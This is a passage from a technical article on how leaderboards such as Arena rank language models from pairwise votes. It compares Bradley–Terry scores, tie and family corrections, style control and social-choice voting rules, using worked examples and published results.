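|---|---|---|
| A beats B | 100% | 82% |
| A beats C | 40% | 58% |
| C beats B | 60% | 78% |

The predicted win totals still match the actual ones. A's predicted total is 5 × (0.82 + 0.58) = 7, and the same check works for B and C. But the model predicts that A will beat C about 58% of the time, and C won 60% of their comparisons.

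When every pair is compared equally often, the scores depend only on each model's total wins. Suppose A had instead beaten B by 4 to 1 and C by 3 to 2, while C beat B by 4 to 1. The totals would again be 7 for A, 6 for C and 2 for B, so every score would be the same. But A would now be the Condorcet winner, and the fitted win rates would be close to the observed ones.

Scores lose information because *m* language models have *m*(*m* − 1)/2 pairwise win rates but only *m* − 1 independent differences in score. Fang and colleagues call the resulting restriction *strong stochastic transitivity*. If X beats Y at least half the time, and Y beats Z at least half the time, then X must beat Z at least as often as the larger of those two rates. In the five-voter example, C beats A in 60% of comparisons and A beats B in all of them, so C would have to beat B every time, but it does so in only 60%. Preferences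 can therefore violate this restriction without forming a cycle.

A cycle always violates Bradley–Terry's assumptions. In the earlier cycle example, B and C have equal totals and therefore equal scores, and A's score is 70 points lower. Bradley–Terry predicts that A will beat B only 40% of the time, although A won 60% of their comparisons.

### Adding copies can change the winner

Suppose we add three exact copies of A to the five-voter example and again compare each pair five times. Each copy gets the same results as A against B and C, and when two copies are compared with each other, each wins 2.5 of the five comparisons on average.

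C beats each of the four versions of A three times and B three times, for 15 wins. Each version of A beats B five times and C twice, and scores 2.5 against each of the other three versions, for 14.5 wins. C now comes first, about 13 points ahead of each version of A, although no voter has changed their mind about A, B or C.

Each extra copy of A gives C three wins but gives each existing version of A only 2.5. One copy reduces A's lead, two produce a tie and three put C ahead. In general, adding copies of a model helps the models that beat it and hurts those that lose to it, relative to the copied model. If preferences fitted Bradley–Terry exactly, copies would not change the true scores, because every comparison would be consistent with the same strengths.

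Arena keeps exact copies off its leaderboard, but it lists closely related models. In July 2026, for example, it added Claude Opus 5 to its text ranking at two settings, "high" and "max". Such pairs act as clones to the extent that their results against other models are similar. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports that developers with more public models tend to have higher top scores. Clones need not be the cause, since a developer with more entries has more chances of a high score, and large developers may build better models. The effect of cloned prompts is discussed later, with the game-theoretic ratings.

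### When some pairs get more votes

A ranking by total wins means little if some models have far more comparisons than others. In a table of results for twelve models that Chiang and colleagues published in 2024, the number of votes per pair ranged from 30 to 3,053. If preferences fit the Bradley–Terry model, uneven sampling makes some scores less precise but does not change the values they converge to. Otherwise, how often each pair is compared can determine the order.

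If the site compares the original three models again but collects 100 votes on A against C and only five on each of the other pairs, with the same win rates as before, C wins 60 of the 100. An ordinary Bradley–Terry fit must now match the A–C result more closely because that pair has far more votes. It puts C about 62 points ahead of A, whereas A was 53 points ahead with equal sampling.

Arena corrects for this by dividing each vote's contribution to the log-likelihood by the probability of drawing that pair. It therefore maximises the sum of

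(1/*q*) × [*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *q* is that probability. In the example, each vote between A and C counts one-twentieth as much as a vote on another pair, and A's 53-point lead returns.

Arena states that this reweighting keeps its scores unbiased whatever the sampling probabilities. This is correct in the sense that the scores estimate the result Arena would get if it sampled every pair equally often, and that result does not depend on the actual sampling. But it still depends on which models are on the list, so reweighting does not correct for clones. It also cannot supply results for two models that were never on the site at the same time, because there are no votes to reweight.

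Reweighting also makes the scores noisier, since a few votes on a rare pair can carry a lot of weight. When Arena introduced an improved version in July 2025, its confidence intervals widened and more models tied, especially in rankings with fewer votes.

### From scores to displayed ranks

A confidence interval shows how much a score might change with a different sample of votes. Until July 2025, Arena computed its intervals with the *bootstrap*. It drew many samples from its votes, allowing the same vote to appear more than once in a sample. It then fitted scores to each sample and measured how much they varied. Arena now uses a formula that gives almost the same intervals with much less computation. Arena-Rank, the open-source software behind its leaderboards, includes this formula and runs more than 30 times faster than the previous version.

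The formula is a *sandwich estimator*. The usual formula for a Bradley–Terry interval assumes that the model is correct. The sandwich version also measures how much the votes actually vary around the model's predictions, so with enough votes it remains valid even when the model is wrong. Chiang and colleagues found in simulations that both kinds of interval contained the true scores about as often as they should.

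A new model with 1,000 votes, the minimum for Arena's ranking, has a 95% interval that extends about 22 points either way. This rough calculation assumes that none of the votes are ties, that all have equal weight, and that the opponents are of similar strength and have scores that are already known precisely. The interval is wide, given that only 56 points separate first place from twentieth. Its width shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it takes four times as many.

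Arena works out each model's rank spread, from best to worst, by comparing its interval with those of the other models. The best rank is one plus the number of models whose entire interval lies above the model's interval. The worst rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the bottom of the model's interval. The paper by Chiang and colleagues reported a rank based on the first count, which resolves overlaps in each model's favor. LMArena introduced the full spread in November 2025.

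A model's rank depends on every model's score, so all the intervals must be correct at the same time, which requires making them wider than they would be for one model alone. When Chiang and colleagues widened the intervals this way for 213,576 votes, only the top two of the 28 models they displayed had a single possible rank. A version of Gemini Pro could have ranked anywhere from third to eighteenth.

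These intervals account for sampling error but not for the error from fitting the wrong statistical model. If each pair in the five-voter example had a million comparisons with the same win rates, the interval for A's lead over C would be very narrow and far from zero, yet C would still win 60% of its comparisons with A. A clear gap between two Bradley–Terry scores therefore shows that one language model has a better overall record, but that model can still lose the direct comparison.

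### Why evaluators still use it

Bradley–Terry can rank two models that have never been compared directly if a chain of other comparisons connects them. If A beats B 75% of the time and B beats C 75% of the time, the odds are 3 to 1 in each case. Bradley–Terry multiplies these odds and predicts that A will beat C by 9 to 1, or 90% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that counting methods are fast and robust but ignore this indirect evidence. Counting wins also rewards models that happen to face weak opponents.

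Lanctot and colleagues tested how much this matters in simulated four-player contests among 20 players of known skill. When they drew players at random and many pairs never met, the Bradley–Terry fit, which they call Elo, came about as close to the true order as their new method, the most accurate in the test. Borda's rule was among the least accurate voting methods. Bradley–Terry was less accurate than the new method when contests matched players of similar skill. But each simulated player had a fixed skill plus random noise, so the test did not include the cycles and mismatches that cause problems for Bradley–Terry.

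The Bradley–Terry model's predictions can also match real votes. In the table of twelve models, GPT-4-Turbo won 68% of its comparisons with the June version of GPT-4, and that version won 59% of its comparisons with Claude 2.1. Multiplying the odds from these two results gives GPT-4-Turbo a predicted win rate of about 75% against Claude 2.1, and it won 76% of their 3,053 comparisons. A ranking by majorities alone would show only that GPT-4-Turbo was better.

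The same table contains a cycle. Claude 2.1 won 52% of its comparisons with Mixtral, Mixtral won 51% against GPT-3.5-Turbo, and GPT-3.5-Turbo won 51% against Claude 2.1. Each pair received between 351 and 869 votes, so differences this small would be common even if the three models were equally good. Because of this uncertainty, Chiang and colleagues placed Mixtral between 4th and 18th and the other two between 6th and 18th.

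## Corrections to the scores, and how far they move the order

Many changes to the Bradley–Terry model still give each language model a single score. Some predict votes better and some reorder the leaderboard, but a change that does one may not do the other. The order depends only on which score is higher, so replacing every predicted win rate of 60% with a more accurate 65% would improve the predictions without changing any model's rank.

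### Swapping the rating algorithm

*Ranking Unraveled* (Daynauth, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) compares four rating algorithms on the same votes: Elo, Bradley–Terry, Glicko and a Markov chain. Glicko stores an uncertainty with each rating and makes larger updates while that uncertainty is high. The Markov chain simulates walkers that move between models. At each step, a walker picks one of its current model's past comparisons at random and usually moves to the winner. The models where walkers spend the most time rank highest.

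One dataset held 244,978 Arena comparisons of 57 models, and each model appeared in between 954 and 30,416 of them. The other, SLAM, held 2,858 comparisons of 11 models, and each model appeared in 501 to 529. The researchers looked for chains in which one model beats a second and the second beats a third, and counted how many chains each ranking kept in order. A random ranking would keep one in six. They also fitted each algorithm to three quarters of the data and used it to predict the number of wins in the rest. They measured accuracy with the F1 score, which is 1 for a perfect prediction. If the prediction is 60 wins and the model gets 50, the F1 score is 0.91.

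| | Chains kept, Arena | Chains kept, SLAM | F1, Arena | F1, SLAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | 77.3% | 56.7% | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| Elo | 68.2% | 52.5% | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Glicko | 56.5% | 53.3% | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Markov chain | 51.4% | 51.7% | 0.77 | 0.88 |

On Arena's data, Bradley–Terry preserved the most chains but predicted wins less well than Elo. Their rankings still had a rank correlation of 0.94. Other pairs of algorithms agreed less, down to 0.74 for Elo and the Markov chain. On SLAM, every pair had a correlation of at least 0.89. Each SLAM model has about the same number of comparisons, so its win rate largely determines its rank under any of the algorithms.

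Daynauth and colleagues attribute Bradley–Terry's lower F1 score to its overestimating models that win far more often than they lose, such as GPT-4-Turbo, with 12,288 wins and 3,979 losses. Such overestimation is odd, because a Bradley–Terry fit reproduces each model's total wins on the votes used to fit it. The cause may be how the study handled ties or turned scores into predicted wins, so the result is weak evidence against Bradley–Terry.

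The finding that Elo is sensitive to its settings is easier to accept. The study tried 100 values of the main setting for each algorithm that has one, and Elo's accuracy varied the most. Bradley–Terry has no such setting. On SLAM, some models' Elo ranks remained unstable even after averaging over 1,000 orderings of the votes, ten times the minimum that Boubdir and colleagues had suggested. The study advises against Elo and recommends Glicko for large, uneven datasets and Bradley–Terry for most others.

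### A separate probability for ties

Arena counts a tie as half a win for each side, which gives no prediction of how often ties occur. A model that Roger Davidson published in 1970 does. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, use it on Arena's votes. If *d* is the gap between A's and B's scores in natural-log units, the three outcomes have probabilities in the proportions

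A wins : B wins : tie = e^(*d*/2) : e^(−*d*/2) : *ν*,

where *ν* sets how common ties are. With *ν* at 1.1, two equal models tie in 35% of comparisons. With a gap of 1, or 174 points on Arena's scale, A wins 49%, B wins 18% and they tie in 33%.

Davidson's model can predict votes much better than a model without ties and still produce the same ranking. If all pairs have the same number of comparisons and share one *ν*, it ranks the language models by wins minus losses, for the same reason that Bradley–Terry ranks them by total wins. Counting each tie as half a win gives the same order. The ranking can change only if *ν* varies between language models or some pairs have more comparisons than others.

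### Why votes between relatives are more decisive

Bradley–Terry also assumes that a given gap in scores implies the same win probability for every pair. The economist Gérard Debreu questioned this kind of assumption in 1960 with an example about two recordings of one piece of music. A listener comparing them attends only to the few details that differ, so a slightly better recording may win most of the time. When the listener compares either recording with a different kind of music, the choice is a matter of taste, and the small difference in quality hardly matters.

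Language models come in families of near-copies. Llama 3 70B won 64.7% of its 7,797 decisive votes (those that named a winner) against the smaller Llama 3 8B. Their results against other models imply only 60.3%. To measure this effect, Bakshi and colleagues multiply the score gap by a factor *k* that depends on how two models are related:

log-odds that A beats B = *k* × (A's score − B's score).

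Unrelated models have *k* = 1. The researchers labelled the relationships from public names and documentation before looking at any votes, then fitted the scores and multipliers together. Their main dataset was Arena's log of 1.8 million votes from April 2023 to August 2024. Dropping ties and pairs with fewer than 50 decisive votes left 1.14 million votes on 2,650 pairs.

| Relationship | Pairs | Multiplier *k* | 95% interval |
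|---|---|---|---|
| Versions of one model | 17 | 1.37 | 1.20 to 1.76 |
| Sizes within one generation | 49 | 1.26 | 1.14 to 1.34 |
| Other models from one lab | 119 | 1.12 | 1.01 to 1.19 |

A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate from 55% to 57%, or from 70% to 76%. One explanation is that each response's appeal varies around the model's score, and that related models vary together. When both do well or badly on the same prompts, much of the variation cancels in a direct comparison, so the higher-scoring model wins more often. If unrelated models varied independently, this multiplier would correspond to a correlation of 0.47 between versions.

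The researchers tested several other explanations. Arena often compares a new model with its predecessor just after launch, when a change in users or prompts could distort the comparison. Dropping each model's first four weeks raised the version multiplier to 1.64, and unrelated models launched within two weeks of each other had a multiplier of 0.99. In a second dataset of 135,634 votes on newer models, giving every model a separate score for each of 20 prompt topics did not remove the effect either.

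The treatment of ties matters more. Votes between related versions end in ties 44% of the time, compared with 35% for unrelated models. Counting ties as half-wins, as Arena does, lowered the three multipliers to 1.19, 1.10 and 1.06. Without ties, the newer votes gave 1.24, 1.15 and 1.17. Together these differ clearly from Bradley–Terry's prediction, but the dataset was too small to establish each multiplier separately.

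Similar wording in two models' responses also predicted more decisive votes. In the newer data, the family labels added almost nothing once the fit included similarity in wording. In the older data they still helped, so similar wording may account for only part of the effect.

### Better odds, nearly the same order

To correct the scores, Bakshi and colleagues added a decisiveness multiplier and a tie multiplier for each of the three relationships, six parameters in all. They judged the result by *log loss*, the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome. On a random fifth of the older votes, log loss fell by 0.00096 from about 1.05, or roughly 0.1%. For votes between related models, it fell by 0.0066. Nearly all of the overall improvement came from the tie parameters.

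The decisiveness multipliers made predictions of the winner only slightly more accurate, but they reduced a consistent error. On the held-out votes between relatives, the log-odds from plain scores were too small and had to be increased by 9% to match the results. With the multipliers, the log-odds had to be increased by 4%.

The correction based on family labels barely changed the leaderboard. Scores changed by 2.2 points on average and by 8 at most. No model moved more than three places, and no two closely related models swapped. A positive multiplier stretches the gap between two models without reversing it, and 89% of the votes were between unrelated models, where *k* stays at 1. A correction based on wording and formatting moved scores by up to 21 points in the newer data. A change that large could move a model several places, since 56 points separate first from twentieth.

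Ameli and colleagues had earlier tried to learn correlations between models from Arena's votes alone, without family labels. Their method gives each pair its own spread, built from a few hidden numbers per language model. A small spread means the pair's votes are decisive. When Bakshi and colleagues tested the method with four extra parameters per language model, it improved log loss by at most 0.2 thousandths and did worse than plain Bradley–Terry on pairs left out of the fitting data. Adding the six family parameters raised the improvement to 1.00 thousandths on random held-out votes from the older log. The useful information therefore came from the labels, because pairwise votes alone contain too little information to identify which pairs are unusual.

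It is less clear whether the correction carries over to future models. The researchers took the multipliers from the older log and used them unchanged to predict votes between related models in the newer one. The gain in predicting winners was 0.14 thousandths, with an interval from −2.92 to 1.68, and the multipliers now made the odds too lopsided. A developer can better tell whether a new version beats the old one by comparing them directly. In simulations, about 260 direct votes gave the win rate to within 3 percentage points, while estimates from votes against other models stayed 2.5 points off no matter how many votes were used.

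Arena users see only two responses at a time, so their votes cannot show how adding a near-copy of one response affects the choice between the two. Bakshi and colleagues therefore gave four model judges sets of three responses. Replacing an unrelated third response with a near-copy of response A raised the odds of choosing response B over A by about 10%, because the near-copy took votes mainly from A. Within single prompts, the increase was about 3%, and its interval included zero. Much of the effect may therefore come from pooling prompts on which the two related models are both strong or both weak.

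### Voters who differ in reliability

The multiplier can instead belong to the voter. If voter *v* has reliability *r*, the log-odds that *v* prefers A to B become

*r* × (A's score − B's score).

A voter who clicks at random has *r* = 0, and careful voters have larger values. Fitting *r* together with the scores gives more weight to votes from voters whose choices agree with the overall pattern. Arena does a cruder version of this by removing anomalous voters, which gives each voter a weight of either one or zero.

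Arena averages fewer than four votes per identifier, too few to estimate most voters' reliability individually. The correction might also have little effect on the order. If voters differ only in reliability, none has a negative *r*, and every voter is equally likely to see any pair, careless votes pull all win rates towards 50%, but the better model still has the higher expected total. The order changes if unreliable voters are concentrated on certain models, or if the voters who look unreliable actually have different tastes. In the second case, giving those voters less weight makes the ranking represent their preferences less.

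### Style control changes what the score means

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction for length and formatting, which Arena calls *style control*. It adds four terms to the score gap:

log-odds that A beats B = A's score − B's score + *c*₁*z*₁ + *c*₂*z*₂ + *c*₃*z*₃ + *c*₄*z*₄.

Each *z* measures how far the two responses differ in one feature, either length or the number of headers, lists or bold passages. LMSYS divide the difference by the sum of the two responses' values, then normalise the result. A gap of 20 tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) therefore matters far more between responses of 20 and 40 tokens than between responses of 500 and 520.

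The fit estimates the coefficients *c* together with the scores. It can separate the effect of style from the effect of the model because the difference in length between the same two models' responses varies from prompt to prompt. If the longer response wins more often than the two models' average results predict, the coefficient for length rises. That coefficient was 0.249, against 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headers and 0.019 for bold text. One unit of normalised length is therefore equivalent to about 43 points on Arena's scale.

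An ordinary score predicts how often a model's responses win as users see them, while a style-controlled score estimates how often they would win if both responses had the same length and formatting. Suppose A and B each win half of their comparisons, but A's responses are on average one unit longer. Their ordinary scores are equal, but B's style-controlled score is about 43 points higher. Style control doesn't change any votes, and it may barely change the predictions for actual responses.

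If A's responses were always exactly one unit longer than B's, raising the length coefficient and lowering A's score by the same amount would leave every prediction for this pair unchanged. The votes between A and B would therefore fit either order equally well, and only votes on other pairs could determine the coefficient.

LMSYS listed the ranks of 20 leading models before and after the correction. These are some of them:

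| Model | Original rank | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (April preview) | 11 | 16 | 21 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

On Arena's hard prompts, correcting for length and formatting raised Claude 3 Opus from 14th to 7th and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2nd to a tie for 1st, while GPT-4o mini fell from 4th to 11th. Correcting for formatting alone moved Claude 3 Opus further than correcting for length alone, although length had the largest coefficient. A model's shift depends on how unusual its style is as well as on the coefficients, and when length is left out, the formatting terms absorb part of length's effect.

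The family correction and style control both used Arena votes up to August 2024, so their effects on rank can be roughly compared. The family correction moved no model more than three places. Style control moved 6 of the 20 listed models further than that, and Grok-2 mini fell twelve places. Arena's tied ranks exaggerate some of these moves, since five of the 20 models had shared sixth place. Still, the difference is what we would expect if changing the question moves ranks more than modelling the noise better does. LMSYS reported no test of style control on held-out votes, so its effect on prediction is unknown.

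Style control may also remove credit for real quality. A step-by-step explanation lengthens a response and can make it more likely to be correct. The length coefficient then includes some of the explanation's value, so the correction penalises models that explain their reasoning. LMSYS acknowledged this problem and proposed randomised experiments to measure the effect of style directly.

### Later adjustments and their present status

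Arena's *Sentiment Control* has since added two features to the list: the number of emojis and the tone of the response, which a Gemini model rates from very negative to very positive. Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these features added, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, while Claude 3.7 rose. But tone can also be part of the task. Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time, which Arena attributes to requests such as "Roast me".

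Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a leaderboard that adjusts for loading time as well as length and formatting. Response speed matters to users, so adjusting for it also changes what the ranking measures.

Arena does not apply style control everywhere. In August 2025 it made Bradley–Terry without style control the default for its search leaderboard, because style affected votes on search differently from votes on ordinary chat. The leaderboard history Arena released in April 2026 includes the text, vision, search and document rankings both with and without style control.

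In July 2026 Arena added an optional ranking that measures accuracy directly instead of using style as a sign of possible inaccuracy. Software extracts checkable claims from sampled responses, and search agents estimate the probability that each claim is true. The response with the higher average probability wins a "factuality battle", by a margin that depends on the difference between the two averages. If only one response makes checkable claims, it ties if they are mostly true and loses if they are mostly false, so a model never loses by making no claims.

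Arena then fits one set of Bradley–Terry scores to both kinds of result, with a default weight of 25% on factuality and 75% on human votes. As the weight on factuality rises, OpenAI's GPT and SpaceXAI's Grok models gain or hold steady, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models lose or hold steady. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.1 drop sharply. Factuality and human preference have only a weak positive correlation across models, so the order depends heavily on the weight. Arena has to choose that weight because it can't be estimated from the votes.

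## Voting rules step by step

Bradley–Terry and its corrections give every model a single score, but many voting rules order the models without one. Some need whole ballots, in which each voter ranks all the models. Others need only the share of comparisons that each model wins against each opponent. Arena has almost no whole ballots, which limits the rules it could use.

### Rules that need whole ballots

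*Plurality* counts how often each model comes first and ignores the rest of the ballot. In the five-voter example, two voters rank the models A, B, C and three rank them C, A, B, so model C wins with three first places to A's two.

In *approval voting*, voters approve every model they find acceptable, and the model with the most approvals wins. If voters rank the models instead, evaluators can count the top *k* models on each ballot as approved, as Lanctot and colleagues did in 2023. The winner can depend on *k*, and the ballots provide no basis for choosing it. When *k* is 1, the rule is the same as plurality and C wins. When *k* is 2, A wins with five approvals, while C gets three and B gets two.

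*Borda's rule*, which gives a model one point for each model below it on a ballot, also puts A first. Plurality, top-*k* approval and Borda are all *scoring rules*, which assign a fixed number of points to each position on a ballot and add up the points across ballots.

*Single transferable vote* (STV) works in rounds. A model that comes first on more than half of the ballots wins. If no model does, the one with the fewest first places drops out, and each of its ballots passes to the next remaining model on that ballot. In the five-voter example, C wins in the first round. Versions with several winners also transfer a winner's votes beyond those needed to win.

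Under STV, a model can lose first place by getting better, which is an awkward flaw for evaluation. An example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* illustrates this. Suppose 17 prompts are the voters. Six rank the models A, B, C, five rank them C, A, B, four rank them B, C, A and two rank them B, A, C. C has the fewest first places, with five, so it drops out. Its ballots pass to A, which beats B by 11 to 6. Now suppose A improves and overtakes B on the last two prompts. B has only four first places left and drops out instead of C. Its ballots pass to C, which beats A by 9 to 8.

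### Rules that need only pairwise results

Borda's rule needs only each model's total wins, so pairwise results are enough to compute it. *Copeland's rule* gives a model one point for each opponent it beats in a majority of their comparisons, whether that majority is 51% or 100%, and half a point for each tie. In the five-voter example, C gets 2 points, A gets 1 and B gets 0.

Halpern and colleagues point out that AI developers often reduce the votes on a pair of responses to one majority label before fitting a Bradley–Terry model. This step changes the resulting order from Borda's to Copeland's, so these developers are using Copeland's rule without naming it.

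*Kemeny–Young* counts how many pairwise votes each possible ranking contradicts and picks the ranking with the fewest. That ranking has the smallest total Kendall-tau distance to the ballots. In the five-voter example, the order C, A, B contradicts 4 of the 15 pairwise votes, while A, C, B contradicts 5.

The Kemeny–Young rule also has a statistical justification. If there is a true order, and each comparison contradicts it with the same probability, below one half, then the Kemeny–Young ranking is the most probable true order. Under Bradley–Terry, mistakes instead become rarer as the gap in strength grows. That seems more realistic for language models, because a voter is more likely to misjudge two nearly equal models than a strong and a weak one.

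*Ranked pairs* takes the majorities one at a time, starting with the largest margin, and locks each one in unless it would complete a cycle with those already locked. In the cycle example, where A beats B in 60% of comparisons, B beats C in 70% and C beats A in 80%, the rule locks C above A and then B above C. Putting A above B would complete the cycle, so it skips that majority, and the final order is B, C, A.

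*Schulze's rule* ranks models by comparing chains of majorities. A chain is as strong as its weakest majority, and one model ranks above another if its strongest chain to the other is stronger than the strongest chain back. In the cycle, the chain from B to A through C has a strength of 70%, while the direct chain from A to B has a strength of 60%, so B ranks above A.

| Rule | Five-voter example | Cycle example |
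|---|---|---|
| Plurality | C, A, B | needs ballots |
| Approval, top two | A, C, B | needs ballots |
| STV | C, A, B | needs ballots |
| Borda | A, C, B | B and C tie, then A |
| Copeland | C, A, B | all three tie |
| Kemeny–Young | C, A, B | B, C, A |
| Ranked pairs | C, A, B | B, C, A |
| Schulze | C, A, B | B, C, A |

The last three rules put B first in the cycle, even though A beats B, because A's majority over B is the narrowest of the three. With 100 comparisons per pair, Kemeny–Young chooses the order B, C, A, which contradicts 110 votes. The next best order, C, A, B, contradicts 130.

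With three models, these rules always resolve a cycle by overturning its narrowest majority. With four, they can produce different orders. Suppose A beats B in 65% of comparisons, B beats C and D in 75% each, C beats D in 62%, and C and D each beat A in 60%. Ranked pairs locks in A's win over B before it reaches A's two narrower defeats, which it then has to skip, so the order is A, B, C, D. Schulze gives the same order. Kemeny–Young instead compares the total number of votes each order contradicts. Overturning A's win contradicts 30 more votes per hundred than it satisfies, while overturning both defeats contradicts 20 more for each, or 40 in total. Kemeny–Young therefore chooses B, C, D, A, which puts A last instead of first.

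The choice of rule can matter much less on a benchmark with an answer key. *Ranking Reasoning LLMs under Test-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that Borda and Copeland both order the models by accuracy if each model answers each question once and each answer is marked right or wrong. The margin between two models is then the difference between their accuracies, so the majorities cannot form a cycle.

### Should the Condorcet winner come first?

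Copeland, Kemeny–Young, ranked pairs and Schulze always put a Condorcet winner first if there is one. No scoring rule does so in every case. Condorcet showed why in 1785 with 81 voters:

| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 30 | A, B, C |
| 1 | A, C, B |
| 29 | B, A, C |
| 10 | B, C, A |
| 10 | C, A, B |
| 1 | C, B, A |

A beats B by 41 to 40 and C by 60 to 21, so A is the Condorcet winner. But A has 31 first places and 39 seconds, while B has 39 firsts and 31 seconds, and both come last on 11 ballots. A scoring rule could put A ahead of B only by giving more points for second place than for first.

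STV can also fail to elect the Condorcet winner. In another of the encyclopedia's examples, with 21 voters and four candidates, only six voters rank the Condorcet winner first, so it would be eliminated in the second round.

The main argument for electing a Condorcet winner is that the result is stable, because no other model could beat the winner in a direct vote. The mathematician Donald Saari disagrees, using the same 81 voters as his example. Thirty of them split evenly between the rankings ABC, BCA and CAB. Each model is first, second and third equally often in this group, so Saari argues that its votes should cancel out. Three more voters hold the reverse rankings, one each, and cancel out in the same way. Of the remaining 48 voters, 28 prefer B to A. A's one-vote majority over B therefore comes entirely from voters whose rankings, taken together, favour no model.

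The disagreement is over whether those votes should cancel. In the group of 30, 20 voters prefer A to B, and anyone who cares only about that choice has no reason to discard their votes. Someone who wants a good overall record may accept Saari's argument. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as favouring broadly acceptable options over those with strong but divided support, and critics object that this rewards blandness.

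### Clones

A rule resists clones if adding or removing copies of a model cannot change whether the winner comes from that group of copies, or which other model wins. Borda fails this test, since three copies of A put C first in the five-voter example.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) points out that the majority result between two models does not depend on which other models are on the list, while an average win rate does. A ranking built from majorities can still change when the list does. Suppose we add a copy of A to the cycle example, where all three models tied. C now wins with 2 Copeland points because it beats both A and the copy. A and its copy each have 1.5 points, from beating B and tying with each other, and B has 1.

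Kemeny–Young also fails. Adding two copies of A makes three versions of it, and each beats B by 20 votes per hundred. Keeping B first now means overturning all three majorities, whose margins total 60. B's win over C has a margin of only 40, so the rule overturns that instead. B drops from first place to last, and the order becomes C, then the three versions of A, then B.

Ranked pairs still puts B first, because it locks in the majorities for C over every version of A, then the majority for B over C, and skips the rest. Schulze also keeps B first, because the copies of A do not make any chain of majorities stronger.

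Lanctot and colleagues do not list clone resistance as a property of STV in their summary, but the single-winner version has it. When a copy is eliminated, its ballots pass to another copy, because the copies are next to one another on every ballot. The last remaining copy has all the support that the original would have had.

### Merging two groups of voters

Leaderboards often have separate rankings for categories such as coding and creative writing. If a model comes first in two categories, readers would expect it to come first when the votes from both are combined. Scoring rules guarantee this because they add each model's points from the two categories. Bradley–Terry also guarantees it if every pair of models is compared equally often within each category, since total wins then determine the order.

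H. Peyton Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in 1978 that no deterministic rule can both guarantee this and always elect a Condorcet winner. The encyclopedia gives a short proof that uses two groups:

| Group | Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | A, B, C |
| 1 | 2 | B, C, A |
| 1 | 2 | C, A, B |
| 2 | 1 | A, B, C |
| 2 | 2 | B, A, C |

In group 2, B is the Condorcet winner and must win alone. Group 1 is a symmetrical cycle, but the rule must still pick one or more winners there. If B is among them, it is the only model that wins in both groups, so it must win the combined vote. But A beats both B and C by 5 to 4 in that vote, so A is the Condorcet winner and must win instead. If the rule picks A or C in group 1, rotating the letters in group 2 produces the same contradiction.

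The proof also covers Kemeny–Young, although *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as the only rule that combines the Condorcet property with consistency and equal treatment of the candidates. That consistency applies to whole rankings. If two groups have the same Kemeny–Young ranking, the combined group has it too, because the numbers of contradicted votes add up. In the proof, B can come first in both groups, but the two groups have no full ranking in common, so this weaker guarantee does not apply.

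The table shows which rules have each property, based on Lanctot and colleagues' summary, with the correction for STV. The last column shows how the amount of computation grows with the number of models, *m*.

| Rule | Elects a Condorcet winner | Resists clones | Respects merged groups | Work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | no | no | yes | *m* |
| Approval, top *k* | no | no | yes | *m* |
| Borda | no | no | yes | *m* |
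| STV, one winner | no | yes | no | *m*² |
| Copeland | yes | no | no | *m*² |
| Kemeny–Young | yes | no | no | *m*! |
| Ranked pairs | yes | yes | no | *m*³ |
| Schulze | yes | yes | no | *m*³ |

No rule in the table both resists clones and ensures that a winner shared by two groups of voters still wins when the groups are merged. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves that no deterministic rule can do both. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) shows that maximal lotteries can, by calculating a probability for each model and drawing the winner at random.

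For a leaderboard, clone resistance seems more valuable than agreement between merged groups. Developers control how many similar models they submit, so they can affect the result if the rule isn't clone-resistant. Evaluators can deal with disagreement between categories by publishing each category's ranking beside the overall one. These considerations favour ranked pairs and Schulze, provided the pairwise results are reliable.

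### When most votes are missing

Scoring rules can be unfair when voters rank only some of the models. Lanctot and colleagues note that plurality gives the same credit for coming first among two models as for coming first among seven, and that a model on 80% of ballots has more chances to score than one on 60%. Each Arena vote is a ballot with two models, so plurality would just count raw wins, which favors the models that the site shows most often.

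Pairwise rules can use incomplete ballots, but missing votes still affect them. Under the formula Lanctot and colleagues use, Copeland treats a pair with no votes as a tie, which helps the weaker model. *LLMs Judge Themselves* (2025) points out that Kemeny–Young can use whatever comparisons are available. This works because a missing vote doesn't count as a disagreement with any ranking.

When pairs are sampled unevenly, the ranking can also depend on how the rule measures a majority. Suppose one pair has a result of 8 to 2 and another has 600 to 400. The margins are 0.6 and 0.2 as shares of the vote, so ranked pairs locks in the ten-vote result first. If it uses vote counts instead, the margins are 6 and 200, and it locks in the thousand-vote result first. Using shares lets a few chance votes override a well-established result, but using counts gives more influence to the pairs that the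 site happened to sample most. If every pair has the same number of votes, both measures give the same order.

Kemeny–Young can also be slow to compute. There are about 2.1 × 10¹³ possible rankings of 16 candidates, and for the 129 models in Arena's 2023–2024 log the number of possible rankings has 218 digits. Some methods avoid checking them all, but the problem is *NP-hard*, which means no known method is fast in every case.

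### Soft Condorcet Optimization

Lanctot and colleagues designed Soft Condorcet Optimization (SCO) to approximate the Kemeny–Young ranking from incomplete data. Like Elo, it gives each model a rating and sorts by rating. Suppose a voter prefers A to B, and their ratings are *a* and *b*. Kemeny–Young would charge a penalty of 1 if *b* is higher than *a* and 0 otherwise. This penalty jumps suddenly, so a small change in a rating usually has no effect and gives no clue about which way to move. SCO replaces it with the smooth penalty

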